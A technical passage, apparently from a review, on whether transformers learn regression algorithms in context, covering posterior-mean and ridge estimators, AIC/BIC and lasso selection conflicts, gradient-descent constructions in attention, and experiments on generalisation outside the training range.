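Var(f(x) | P) + (m − E[f(x) | P])²

The model can change only the second term, which is zero when m = E[f(x) | P]. The best answer is therefore the average of the training functions' outputs at x, weighted by each function's probability given the examples. Panwar and colleagues call this the posterior mean estimator and define it for prompts generated by functions in the support of the training distribution. If no training function could have produced the prompt, these probabilities are undefined.

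For linear functions, the average output is also the output of the average function: E[w·x | P] = E[w | P]·x. So the best prediction always equals the prediction of a single parameter vector. A model may reach that value without computing the vector, as in the straight-line example, where a weighted sum of two outputs gave the prediction.

When the parameters and the noise are both normally distributed, the average can be worked out exactly. Let each parameter have mean 0 and variance τ², and let the noise have variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of w given the examples is proportional to

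exp(−Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² / 2σ²) · exp(−|w|² / 2τ²)

The first factor measures how well w fits the examples, and the second how common w is in training. Their product is again a normal density, whose mean is at its peak. To find the peak, take the logarithm and multiply by −2σ². The best w then minimises

Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + (σ²/τ²)|w|²

This is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) gives the solution for τ = 1 as ŵ = (XXᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹Xy, where the columns of X are the context inputs, y is the list of outputs and I is the identity matrix. As the noise goes to zero, the penalty disappears and the formula becomes least squares. In this setting, the best possible predictions come from an estimate of the parameters. With enough noise-free examples, the estimate is exact for every w, including values that almost never occur in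 training.

With other training distributions, the parameter estimate that minimises expected squared error can be a value that no training function has. In one experiment, Panwar and colleagues set the first parameter to 3 in half of the training functions and to −3 in the other half. Before the model has seen any examples, the best estimate of this parameter is 0.

The contrast with ridge regression is sharpest when training uses a finite set of functions, with parameter vectors β₁ to β_T, all equally likely. The average then becomes a sum:

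M(P) = Σₜ sₜ βₜ·x, where sₜ is proportional to exp(−Σᵢ(yᵢ − βₜ·xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

The shares sₜ add up to 1, and training functions that fit the examples better get larger shares. Suppose training included only the lines x and 2x, with noise of variance 1, and the context comes from a new line, 3x. Every example has input 1, and the noise happens to be zero, so every output is exactly 3. The table compares the slope implied by this average with the ridge estimate for normally distributed slopes of variance 1.

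| Examples | Average over the slopes 1 and 2 | Ridge regression, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.97 |

With one example, the average over the training slopes happens to be closer to 3 than the ridge regression estimate is. With more examples, the average moves to 2, which is the training slope nearest to 3 and the highest value the average can take, while the ridge estimate approaches 3.

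The context from 3x is inside the training support, because with normally distributed noise any training function could in principle have produced any list of outputs. So the loss determines the best answer for this context, unlike in the off-support case described above, but that answer is wrong for 3x. Turnbull and Simon conclude that a model trained on a finite set of functions generalises to new ones only if it fails to reach the minimum of its training loss.

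### When identifying and predicting conflict

When the examples are noisy, the goals of identifying the function and predicting its outputs can conflict. Statisticians know this conflict from model selection, where they first decide which parameters are zero and then estimate the others.

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, studied the conflict using two common selection rules, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, work through a one-parameter case that is enough to show the conflict. The outputs are either pure noise or βx plus noise. Suppose the noise has variance 1, the n inputs have mean square 1, and β̂ is the least-squares slope. AIC keeps the slope if nβ̂² is above 2, and BIC keeps it if nβ̂² is above log n. Otherwise, each rule sets the slope to zero.

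If the true slope is zero, AIC wrongly keeps it in about 16% of data sets, however large n is. BIC is consistent, meaning that its probability of choosing correctly tends to 1 as n grows, whether the true slope is zero or any fixed nonzero value.

The drawback of BIC is that it makes larger errors on small slopes. With 10,000 examples, it drops any estimated slope smaller than about 0.03 in absolute value. If the true slope is 0.015, BIC drops it in about 94% of data sets, and its mean squared error is about 2.4 times that of keeping the least-squares slope. For true slopes at half the threshold, this ratio grows without limit as n increases, roughly as (log n)/4. The corresponding ratio for AIC stays bounded.

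Yang proved that the worst-case error of any consistent selection rule must shrink more slowly than the best achievable rate. Bayesian model averaging does not avoid this problem. Yang gave a more precise version in a later talk, *Understanding the Literature on Model Selection and Model Combination* (2008). If the probability of wrongly keeping the parameter falls as qₙ, the worst-case error is at least of order (−log qₙ)/n, so a rule that makes this mistake less often has a larger worst-case error.

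*Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) notes that Yang measured the error at the inputs already observed, so the conflict can arise without a shift in the inputs. It also occurs outside regression. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves a similar result for choosing the number of components in a mixture of distributions.

Casella and Consonni object that the proof relies on an artificial sequence of slopes, in which the slope for each n must be just small enough to escape detection. If a sequence has the same form but lies slightly above the detection threshold, the selection rule is correct with probability tending to 1. They argue that statisticians should leave the undetectable slopes out of the comparison, and show that consistency and the best worst-case rate are then compatible. This is reasonable for someone who studies one fixed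 slope and keeps collecting data, but less convincing for in-context learning, where the context has a limited length and a learner required to be accurate on every function in the class must also be accurate on those slopes.

The same conflict arises in everyday use of the lasso, a popular relative of ridge regression. Its penalty is proportional to the sum of the parameters' absolute values instead of their squares, which sets some parameters exactly to zero and so removes their inputs from the model. Users normally choose the strength of the penalty to minimise prediction error, but *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection* (Leng, Lin and Wahba, 2006) shows that this choice often selects the wrong inputs.

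In their simplest example there are two inputs, and only the first affects the output. The lasso moves both least-squares estimates towards zero by the same amount γ. A γ large enough to remove the second input also shrinks the first parameter, which harms prediction unless least squares overestimated that parameter by at least as much. Let δ₁ and δ₂ now be the errors of the two least-squares estimates. The best γ for prediction selects the right inputs only if δ₁ ≥ |δ₂|, that is, if δ₁ + δ₂ and δ₁ − δ₂ are both at least zero. These two quantities are independent and each is positive half the time, so the best γ for prediction selects the right inputs with probability 1/4, regardless of the number of examples or the correlation between the inputs.

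Leng and colleagues also simulated data with true parameters (3, 1.5, 0, 0). Across sample sizes from 40 to 4,000 and correlations from 0 to 0.9, the lasso's squared error was 54% to 67% of the least-squares error, yet the lasso selected the correct inputs in only 9% to 20% of the data sets. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that, in an example where the number of inputs grows with the number of observations, the lasso with the best penalty for prediction selects the wrong inputs with probability tending to 1. A larger penalty can make the selection consistent.

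These results concern identifying which parameters are exactly zero, a stricter test than estimating their values approximately. With 4,000 examples and uncorrelated inputs, the lasso chose the wrong set of inputs in 85% of the simulated data sets, but by the error formula its estimates were typically within about 0.03 of (3, 1.5, 0, 0).

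## The case that transformers carry out regression

When noise-free examples determine a linear function, least squares both identifies the function and predicts its outputs, so the two goals no longer conflict. In 2022 and 2023, several research groups argued that transformers trained on such examples learn a similar procedure, with their layers carrying out the steps of a standard regression algorithm on the examples in the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* still treats in-context learning as algorithmic, but adds that the training distribution shapes the algorithm. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found errors outside the training range that the original view does not predict. Nearly all the evidence for that view comes from small transformers trained from scratch on regression, not from language models.

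### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, but it can also fit a linear function to data. It starts from some choice of parameters and repeatedly moves them a short way in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For n examples and the error

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

a step of size η changes w by −(η/n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. Starting from w = 0, one step gives w = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction at a query x is

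w·x = (η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

A single attention layer can compute exactly this sum, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). Their layer uses linear attention, which leaves out the exponential and weights each position by its raw score. Apart from a change of sign that cancels at the end, it works as follows:

1. Each example enters the layer as one vector, (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query enters as (x, 0).
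2. The layer computes the score of example i as xᵢ·x, ignoring the outputs.
3. It multiplies each score by the output yᵢ and adds up the results.
4. A fixed weight multiplies the total by η/n.

For f(x) = 3x, with examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) and a query of 10, the sum is 3·10 + 6·20 = 150. With a step size of η = 0.4, the prediction is 150·0.4/2 = 30, which is correct. However, η is part of the model's weights and stays fixed after training. If the examples are (2, 6) and (4, 12), which lie on the same line, the sum is 600 and the prediction is 120, four times the right answer. With one parameter, the correct step size is 1 divided by the mean square of the inputs, which is 0.4 for the first pair of examples and 0.1 for the second.

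Stacking layers gives more steps. Each layer updates the prediction at the query and subtracts its fit from the examples' outputs, and the next layer fits what remains. With η = 0.2 and the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), the first layer fits a slope of 1.5 and leaves outputs of 1.5 and 3. The second layer adds 0.75 to the slope, and the total slope approaches 3 as more layers are added.

The hidden states in this construction contain the inputs, the remaining outputs and the prediction, but they don't need to contain w. The layer predicts from a weighted sum of outputs, like the earlier formula that extended a straight line without computing its slope. So a transformer could match gradient descent perfectly without storing the parameters anywhere.

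### Constructions for ridge regression and least squares

*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2023) proves that ordinary transformers, with softmax attention and feed-forward networks, can also carry out these algorithms. One layer can copy numbers between positions, multiply them, divide them or apply a linear map. A chain of such layers can carry out a step of gradient descent or a step of ridge regression.

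Ridge regression is harder because its formula requires the inverse of a matrix. The Sherman–Morrison formula avoids computing the inverse from scratch by updating it for one example at a time, using only multiplications and a division. After the first example it gives

w = y₁x₁ / (λ + x₁·x₁)

With x₁ = 1 and λ = 1, this halves the observed output, as ridge regression did in the earlier example with one noisy observation. For functions with d parameters, the construction needs on the order of d² entries in its hidden states, while gradient descent needs only on the order of d.

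For straight lines with an intercept, Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, gave weights for a two-layer transformer that computes the least-squares answer directly. Its hidden states have only four entries. The formula is

prediction at x = ȳ + (C/V)(x − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the context inputs and outputs, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is their covariance with the outputs. The first layer subtracts the averages, and the second computes C and V. Attention can multiply and add but not divide, so the construction uses normalisation for the division. It places V and −V in two entries of a vector and much smaller numbers proportional to C in the other two. The standard deviation of the vector is then almost exactly proportional to V, and dividing by it leaves C/V where the formula needs it.

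An earlier construction, in Hagiwara's *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), was accurate only for long contexts because its averages included the query along with the examples. The newer one excludes the query. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that researchers have also found constructions for the lasso, and it extends the approach to logistic regression, a method for predicting which of two categories an input belongs to.

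The main objection is that a transformer's ability to implement a rule does not show that a trained transformer uses it. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs show how large a transformer is sufficient to implement an algorithm, not whether training finds that algorithm. Hagiwara tested the two-layer construction by training a transformer of the same size ten times. The conditions favoured the construction, since the training target was the least-squares prediction and a penalty pushed unneeded output weights towards zero.

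The standard deviation used in normalisation closely followed V in only two of the ten runs, with a correlation above 0.9 between their reciprocals. One of these was the most accurate run, with a mean squared error of 0.000058. In another run, the correlation was 0.46 and the error was 0.00009, so accurate predictions did not require this mechanism. In the experiments with Hagiwara's earlier construction, the most accurate run had a correlation of only 0.51.

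Four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size had an error of 0.000061, almost the same as the best run. We therefore cannot tell from prediction error on the training distribution which of the two algorithms a model uses. Hagiwara suspects that two layers are too few for four steps, which would make the direct formula more likely in a model this small, and leaves larger models to future work.

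### What training finds in a single layer

The objection has a good answer for one layer of linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on linear functions with 10 parameters. Each prompt had 10 noise-free examples, and every input coordinate lay between −1 and 1. They compared the trained layer with their hand-built one, which used the best step size for these tasks.

On 10,000 new tasks, the trained and hand-built layers agreed almost perfectly in their predictions and in their implied parameters, which an observer computes from how the predictions change with the query. Since different algorithms can make the same predictions, the researchers also compared the weights. After they corrected for scale, averaging the two layers' weights produced a layer with the same error as either.

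The two layers still matched when the researchers widened the range of the inputs or multiplied the parameters by a constant, but both predicted poorly. With the training inputs, the best single step of gradient descent has a normalised error of about 0.5. Doubling the range of the inputs raises it to about 5, five times the error of always answering zero. Least squares makes no error with either range.

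Zhang and colleagues proved that an idealised version of training, with infinitely many prompts, infinitely small steps and a suitable random start, leads to a layer of this kind. They showed that this training reaches the lowest possible loss even though the loss is not convex, which can in principle cause training to settle on a worse solution.

In their setting, the parameters are independent with variance 1, the inputs have covariance matrix Λ, and each training prompt has N examples. After training, the prediction for a prompt with M examples is

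x·Γ⁻¹(1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ, where Γ = Λ + (Λ + tr(Λ)I)/N

and tr(Λ) is the sum of the input variances. When the d inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, this is one step of gradient descent with η = N/(N + d + 1). For other inputs, Γ⁻¹ replaces the single step size and sets a different one for each direction. Such a step is called preconditioned gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes linear transformers with several layers that also correspond to preconditioned gradient descent when their weights satisfy a sparsity condition.

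This result shows what training finds in the simplest case, but it does not explain the accuracy of larger models. In the setting of Garg and colleagues, with 20 parameters and 40 examples, the formula gives η ≈ 0.66 and a normalised error of 0.34 for the single layer, while their 12-layer transformer had an error of 0.0006. With more examples in the test prompt, the single layer's predictions settle at 66% of the right value, which leaves a normalised error of 0.12. Only longer training prompts lower this limit.

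### Why changing the inputs breaks the learned step

The formula shows how the trained layer responds to each kind of shift when training and test prompts are long. Function shift does no harm, because the predictions are proportional to the outputs in the context. If the parameters become 100 times as large, so do the predictions. Query shift is also harmless if the query does not depend on the context and the context inputs come from the training distribution. Even if the outputs are noisy or come from a nonlinear function, the layer predicts about as well as the best linear function.

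Input shift is the exception. Multiplying every input by c also multiplies the outputs by c, so the average of yᵢxᵢ grows by c². The layer's predictions then become c² times the right answer, which is why doubling the inputs in the example above made the prediction four times too large. Least squares avoids this error. Its estimate is

ŵ = ((1/M) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ

Multiplying the inputs by c divides the first factor by c² and multiplies the second by c², so the changes cancel. Least squares computes the covariance of the inputs in each context, while the trained layer has the training covariance built into its weights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that similar predictions in some settings do not make the layer's algorithm the same as least squares.

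They then investigated whether more varied training would help, drawing new input variances for every prompt. Training again reached the lowest possible loss, but a single layer still has to use the same multiplier a for every prompt. With long prompts, its prediction for an input of variance λ is aλ times the right answer. The best multiplier minimises

E[λ(aλ − 1)²]

which gives a = E[λ²]/E[λ³]. If the variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, a is 2/6, so on average the layer predicts one third of the right value. The limitation is in the architecture, since no fixed multiplier suits every variance.

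Zhang and colleagues also tried varied training on GPT-2-style transformers, which have more flexible layers. Models trained on a single covariance handled inputs with different variances as long as the variances averaged 1, as in training. They failed when the inputs were doubled or tripled, which makes the variances 4 or 9 times as large. Models trained on varied covariances did better on the larger inputs but still did not match least squares at the largest scale. Unlike a single linear layer, these models can partly adjust to the inputs in the context, and varied training improves this ability.

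Every model's error also spiked when the test context was longer than the contexts in training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the spike comes from the numbers that mark each position in the prompt. Training never adjusts these numbers for positions beyond the longest training prompt, so they keep their random starting values.

### Which algorithm deeper models match

With more layers, von Oswald and colleagues' linear transformers outperformed plain gradient descent run for the same number of steps. The researchers could match the transformers with a variant they called GD++, which also changes the inputs at each step. GD++ shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which makes the eigenvalues more alike and lets gradient descent converge faster.

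A two-layer model that used the same weights in both layers matched GD++ almost perfectly, even on shifted data. For a five-layer model, the researchers had to tune two numbers per layer, and averaging the trained and hand-built weights increased the error even after the simple scale correction. The match was looser far from the training range. Models with softmax attention and normalisation also matched less closely. The evidence for gradient descent is therefore weaker for deeper models, partly because the researchers tuned the comparison algorithm.

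Akyürek and colleagues compared trained transformers with several textbook methods. Their main model had 16 layers and learned linear functions with 8 parameters from noise-free examples. For almost any number of examples, the squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares, divided by 8, was below 0.01. Nearest-neighbour averaging, ridge regression and one step of gradient descent matched the model's predictions less closely. With fewer than 8 examples, the model's predictions followed the solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters, as least squares does.

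The predictions of one-layer models were closest to those of a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more matched least squares. Hidden states with 16 entries were enough for ridge-like predictions on problems with 8 parameters, although the construction in the proof needs on the order of 64. The trained models therefore seem to have found a method that needs smaller hidden states than the one in the proof.

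The researchers also varied the noise variance σ² and the parameter variance τ² in training. The best λ for ridge regression is their ratio, σ²/τ². The table gives the mean squared difference between the transformer's predictions and each method's, divided by 8 and averaged over prompts with too few examples to determine the parameters.

| σ²/τ² | Ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ² | Least squares |
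|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.00003 | 0.00013 |
| 1/4 | 0.00003 | 0.0015 |
| 4/9 | 0.00006 | 0.0041 |

At every noise level, the transformer's predictions were closest to those of ridge regression with the best λ for that level. The match is precise, but any model close to the lowest training loss would show it on prompts from the training distribution, whatever its internal computation. Comparing implied parameters has the same problem, because Akyürek and colleagues computed them from queries of the same kind. Prompts unlike those in training are a better test of which algorithm the model uses.

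### Garg and colleagues' tests under shift

Garg and colleagues gave their 12-layer transformer several kinds of unfamiliar prompts. In one test, each input coordinate kept the same sign across all the context examples, while the query's signs could differ. A model that copied from nearby examples would do badly on this test. With 40 examples, the transformer's normalised error was 0.004, higher than its usual 0.0006 but still small.

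In another test, all the inputs lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace, so 10 examples were enough to determine the output for any query in that subspace. The model's error was 0.036 after 10 examples and 0.0014 after 20. When the query was at right angles to every context input, so that the examples carried no information about the answer, the model correctly predicted values close to zero.

The most informative test added noise to the outputs, although the model had trained only on noise-free examples. With noisy outputs, the error of least squares has an unusual peak near 20 examples, where there is just enough data to fit every parameter and the fit magnifies the noise. The transformer's error also peaked there, and it closely followed that of least squares when the number of examples was not close to 20. With more than 20 examples, noisy outputs generally fit no linear function, so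 such prompts could not have appeared in training. Because the training loss did not determine the model's answers to these prompts, its agreement with least squares on them is stronger evidence of regression than agreement on prompts like those in training.

The results were more mixed when the researchers multiplied either the parameters or all the inputs by a constant. The table shows the errors with 40 examples.

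| Factor | Parameters scaled | Inputs scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Least squares has zero error in every case. Scaling the inputs raised the deeper model's error far more than scaling the parameters did, as the theory for a single layer would suggest. But after the inputs were tripled, a single layer's predictions would be nine times the correct values, giving a normalised error of 64, so the deeper model must largely adjust to the new scale. It is less robust than a single layer to scaling the parameters. Tripling them raised its error about 46-fold, whereas a single layer's predictions would triple along with the correct values.

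The transformer also performed worse when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. Garg and colleagues made the variance in the i-th direction proportional to 1/i². The transformer matched least squares up to 10 examples, but then its error stopped falling. Larger models usually did better under such shifts from the training distribution, even when they were only slightly better on prompts like those in training.

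Training on other function classes produced different behaviour. A transformer trained on functions in which only 3 of the 20 parameters were nonzero came close to the lasso. Its error after 10 examples was 0.09, compared with 0.08 for the lasso. Another transformer, trained on functions computed by small neural networks, could also predict linear functions. Its error on them was 0.05 after 50 examples, close to the 0.04 of a neural network that Garg and colleagues trained on the same examples by a form of gradient descent. Least squares would have reached zero error after 20 examples, so what this transformer had learned was not linear regression, although it did extend beyond the training functions.

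### Searching the hidden states for the parameters

Akyürek and colleagues also tested whether a trained model's hidden states encode quantities that a regression algorithm would compute. They used probes, which are small networks trained to predict a chosen quantity from another model's hidden states while that model's weights stay fixed. For linear functions with four parameters, they probed each layer of a 16-layer transformer for the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ and the least-squares parameters.

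The probes recovered the sum accurately from around layer 7 and the parameters from around layer 12. A regression algorithm would be expected to compute them in this order, since the least-squares formula uses the sum. The probes could not recover either quantity from the input layer. As a control, the researchers probed a transformer trained on a single fixed function, which did not have to learn anything from its context. The probes recovered the sum significantly less accurately from this model.

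These results are the most direct evidence for parameter recovery from this period, but Akyürek and colleagues call them preliminary. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer worked better than linear ones, which suggests that the model does not store the parameters in the simple form that the constructions use. A nonlinear probe can do part of the calculation itself, since the hidden states carry information about the examples, which determine the parameters. Even if the model computes the parameters, probes cannot show that its predictions depend on them.

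## What happens when functions or inputs leave the training range

Garg and colleagues scaled their functions and inputs by at most a factor of three, and only scaling the inputs caused large errors. In later experiments, which used larger factors or took inputs from regions left out of training, the transformers' predictions no longer matched those of least squares. All of these experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on regression, not language models.

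### Steeper lines

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher trained more than 30 transformers on straight lines f(x) = ax + b. The models ranged from one layer with one attention head to 18 layers with eight heads each. For the models in the table below, a, b and the inputs came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At test time, the researchers kept the input distribution the same and increased the standard deviation of a and b in steps up to 10. Each score is an average over 100 lines, with 64 prompts per line and 41 points per prompt.

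When the test lines' parameters are drawn with a standard deviation of 10, about 94% of the lines have at least one parameter beyond ±3, compared with 0.5% of training lines. The table shows the MSE.

| Standard deviation of a and b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 26.9 | 153.2 |
| 12 layers, 8 heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| 18 layers, 8 heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 64.6 |
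| Average of the three nearest examples | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 4.01 |
| Always zero | 2.19 | 7.05 | 19.22 | 52.23 | 199.31 |

Least squares would have zero error in every column. Larger models did better throughout, but at a standard deviation of 10, even the 18-layer model typically missed by 57% of the typical size of an output. Its error there was 16 times that of averaging the outputs of the three nearest examples, although the model does better than this method within the training range.

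The nearest-example rule is no more accurate outside the training range, with a normalised error of about 0.014 at a standard deviation of 1 and 0.020 at 10. Because the rule averages outputs, multiplying every output by ten also multiplies its prediction and error by ten. The transformers' predictions do not grow in proportion, so the rule becomes more accurate than the 18-layer model between standard deviations of 3 and 4.

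Within the training range, the transformers are clearly not averaging the outputs of nearby examples. In one test, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher gave a model three examples of f(x) = x, at inputs of 0.0144, −0.4471 and −0.6244. For a query of −0.5978, the model predicted −0.5951, whereas averaging the three outputs would give −0.3524.

### Where predictions level off

The researchers also plotted predictions for individual functions. They used models trained on inputs and parameters drawn uniformly between −5 and 5, because this limits training outputs to between −30 and 30. For f(x) = 9x, their largest model's predictions followed the line where the true output was within this range. Outside it, the predictions were nearly constant, close to 30 or −30.

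Naim, Fouilhé and Asher call these limits boundary values and found them in every transformer they tested, including attention-only models. Models trained on draws from a normal distribution have them too, although their training outputs have no fixed maximum. For f(x) = 10x, the limits were about ±13.7 for a 12-layer model and ±12 for a 6-layer one. When the true outputs went much further beyond the limits, the predictions stopped being constant and varied erratically between the two limits.

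These erratic predictions distinguish the models from a program that computes least squares correctly but cuts off its predictions at −13.7 and 13.7. When a and b have a standard deviation of 10, that program's MSE would be about 41. The 12-layer transformer's MSE was 73.5, so the cut-off alone would account for little more than half of it.

The limits also depend on how a prompt leaves the training range. Naim, Bolte and Asher kept the context in range and moved only the query further outside it. The predictions settled at one constant for large positive queries and another for large negative ones, whichever function the context came from. In a model for straight lines that used small networks to encode and decode its numbers, the constants were −0.39 and 0.15, although training outputs ranged from −2 to 2. The 2024 paper's conjecture that models memorise the largest and smallest training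 outputs would fit the levels near ±30, but not these constants.

### Polynomials with larger coefficients

Naim, Bolte and Asher trained a separate 12-layer transformer for polynomials of each degree from 1 to 6. They drew inputs and coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1 in training, then widened only the coefficient range. They compared the transformers with two kinds of kernel method, which predict from the query's similarity to each context input. Nadaraya–Watson regression averages the context outputs, giving more weight to nearby inputs. Kernel ridge regression applies the ridge penalty to a larger class of functions, here polynomials.

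The table gives the MSE for degree 1. The last row is calculated for a hypothetical program that computes least squares and cuts off its predictions at −2 and 2, the most extreme outputs of any training line.

| Coefficients between | −1 and 1 | −2 and 2 | −3 and 3 | −5 and 5 | −10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Nadaraya–Watson | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 2.75 |
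| Kernel ridge regression | 0.000022 | 0.000094 | 0.00021 | 0.00067 | 0.0023 |
| Least squares with a cut-off | 0 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 25.9 |

From the first column to the last, the mean squared output grows 100-fold. The kernel methods' errors grow by similar factors, 120 and 105, so they hardly change relative to the outputs, while the transformer's error grows three-million-fold. Its normalised MSE rises from 0.00002 to 0.02 when the range doubles, and reaches 0.65 at the widest range. The other degrees gave similar results, with normalised MSEs between 0.53 and 0.68 at the widest range. Naim, Bolte and Asher call the sudden rise a cliff and argue that a standard regression algorithm would not produce one.

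However, least squares with a cut-off on its outputs shows almost the same pattern, with no error until some outputs pass 2 and a rapid increase after that. Its MSE is close to the transformer's for coefficients up to 2 and up to 10, and about a quarter lower for coefficients up to 3. Average errors under this shift therefore give little reason to think that the transformer learned a wrong rule rather than a correct rule with limited outputs. The model retrained without the final normalisation made errors of similar size, which is some evidence against the limited-output explanation.

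### Multiplying the outputs in the context

Naim, Bolte and Asher also ran a test that does not depend on whether the predictions are right. They took ordinary prompts, multiplied every output in the context by a factor α, and checked whether the model's predictions grew by the same factor. Many regression methods must pass this label-scaling test because their predictions have the form

M(P) = c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + cₖyₖ

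where each cⱼ depends on the inputs and the query but not on the outputs. If every output is α times as large, so is the sum. Least squares has this form, as do ridge regression with a fixed penalty, both kernel methods and the averaging of neighbours.

Gradient descent also multiplies its parameter estimate by α when the outputs are multiplied by α, provided that it starts from zero and its step size does not depend on the outputs. Its first estimate is a weighted sum of the outputs, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Each further step adds another such sum, so the property holds after any number of steps. It would fail for a nonzero starting point, because the starting parameters would not scale with α.

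The researchers measured the ratio

r(α) = average of |M(P with outputs multiplied by α)| / (α · average of |M(P)|)

which is 1 for any method of this form. A value of 1 would not prove that a model uses such a method, since the ratio only compares averages, but a value clearly below 1 rules it out. For the transformers, the ratio fell well below 1 as α grew, both with and without the final normalisation. For least squares and kernel ridge regression, it stayed close to 1.

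Scaling the outputs in a noise-free prompt is the same as scaling all the parameters, so the label-scaling test is a kind of function shift. It rules out more than an ordinary measurement of error does. For example, a large error on steep lines is compatible with gradient descent that stops too early, but that procedure would still pass the label-scaling test. Since the transformers fail the test, they cannot be using that procedure on these prompts, at least not in its pure form.

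A cut-off on predictions would again be enough to make a method fail. For the line 0.5x + 0.5 and a query of 0.5, least squares predicts 0.75. When the example outputs are multiplied by 10, it predicts 7.5. A cut-off at 2 would reduce this prediction to 2, about 27% of the value the test requires.

Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, ran a similar test on a model that had to output the parameters themselves. Each prompt contained 20 noise-free examples of a linear function with five parameters, and a 12-layer transformer had to return all five. The researchers generated the context inputs so that the problems were equally well conditioned at every scale. They then made the parameters, and with them the outputs, ten times as large. (They describe this as scaling the inputs, because the outputs are part of what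 the model receives, but the regression inputs did not change.)

The MSE of the returned parameters became about 10⁸ times as large. If a method's estimates scale with the outputs, making the outputs ten times as large would multiply the MSE by only 100. Gradient descent with a fixed number of steps reached roughly the same precision at every scale. This transformer does not have to apply the parameters to a query, so a faulty final step from parameters to prediction cannot explain its failure, but a limit on the numbers it can output could.

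### New inputs of the same size

A cut-off cannot explain failures in which the outputs stay within the training range. Naim, Bolte and Asher trained a model on straight lines with inputs between 0 and 1, then tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. The test inputs are no larger in absolute value than in training, and if the coefficients are drawn symmetrically around zero, as in the main experiments, the outputs have the same distribution as in training. The model was accurate on the original interval, but its predictions got much worse as soon as the inputs fell below 0.

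The same pattern appeared with a single function, f(x) = 1.5x + 1.5, whose coefficients were within the training support. The model was again trained on inputs between 0 and 1. As the input interval gradually shifted away from this range, the predictions failed abruptly, although the function had not changed.

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested the same idea in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, using 20-dimensional inputs and a GPT-2-style transformer. They trained the model only on inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace, while the 20 parameters could take any values. They then tested it on inputs from the training subspace, from the 10-dimensional subspace orthogonal to it, or from the whole space.

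The transformer predicted well on inputs from the training subspace, but its error rose steeply on inputs from the other subspace. Inputs and outputs have the same typical size in both subspaces, and least squares needs ten examples to predict exactly in either. When the researchers blended the two kinds of input, the error grew gradually with the share from the new subspace. The model was not simply ignoring the new directions, because its error did not match that of least squares applied only to the familiar part of each input. Restricting the parameters to a subspace instead of the inputs gave very similar results.

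This is strong evidence that least squares does not describe what the model does, but weak evidence about what transformers can learn. Least squares treats all input directions alike, whereas the transformer processes its inputs with trained weights, and half of the directions were absent from its training data.

The hidden states also differed between the two subspaces. For prompts like those in training, the final hidden states varied mainly along two directions that were almost the same from prompt to prompt. Hill and colleagues used this pattern to define a region meant to contain 95% of such prompts. It contained 94% of new prompts from the training subspace but only 19% of those from the other subspace. For a transformer trained on the whole space, the figures were 91% and 93%. A check like this might warn users that a prompt is outside the training range, but Hill and colleagues have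 not yet established reliable thresholds for it.

### Comparison with the earlier results

The earlier and later findings conflict less than their descriptions suggest. Much of the difference comes from how far the researchers moved the functions outside the training range. The table compares normalised errors for three 12-layer transformers of the same design when the functions' parameters are multiplied by the same factor.

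| Model | Factor 2 | Factor 3 | Factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 20 inputs, normal draws | 0.0016 | 0.028 | Not tested |
| Naim, Fouilhé and Asher, straight lines, normal draws | Below 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Naim, Bolte and Asher, straight lines, uniform draws | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The scores are not perfectly comparable, because Garg and colleagues' are for 40 examples while the others also average over shorter contexts. Even so, the two models trained on draws from a normal distribution have similar errors at a factor of 3. Garg and colleagues described their model as relatively robust to this shift, while Naim, Fouilhé and Asher tested up to a factor of 10 and reported a failure.

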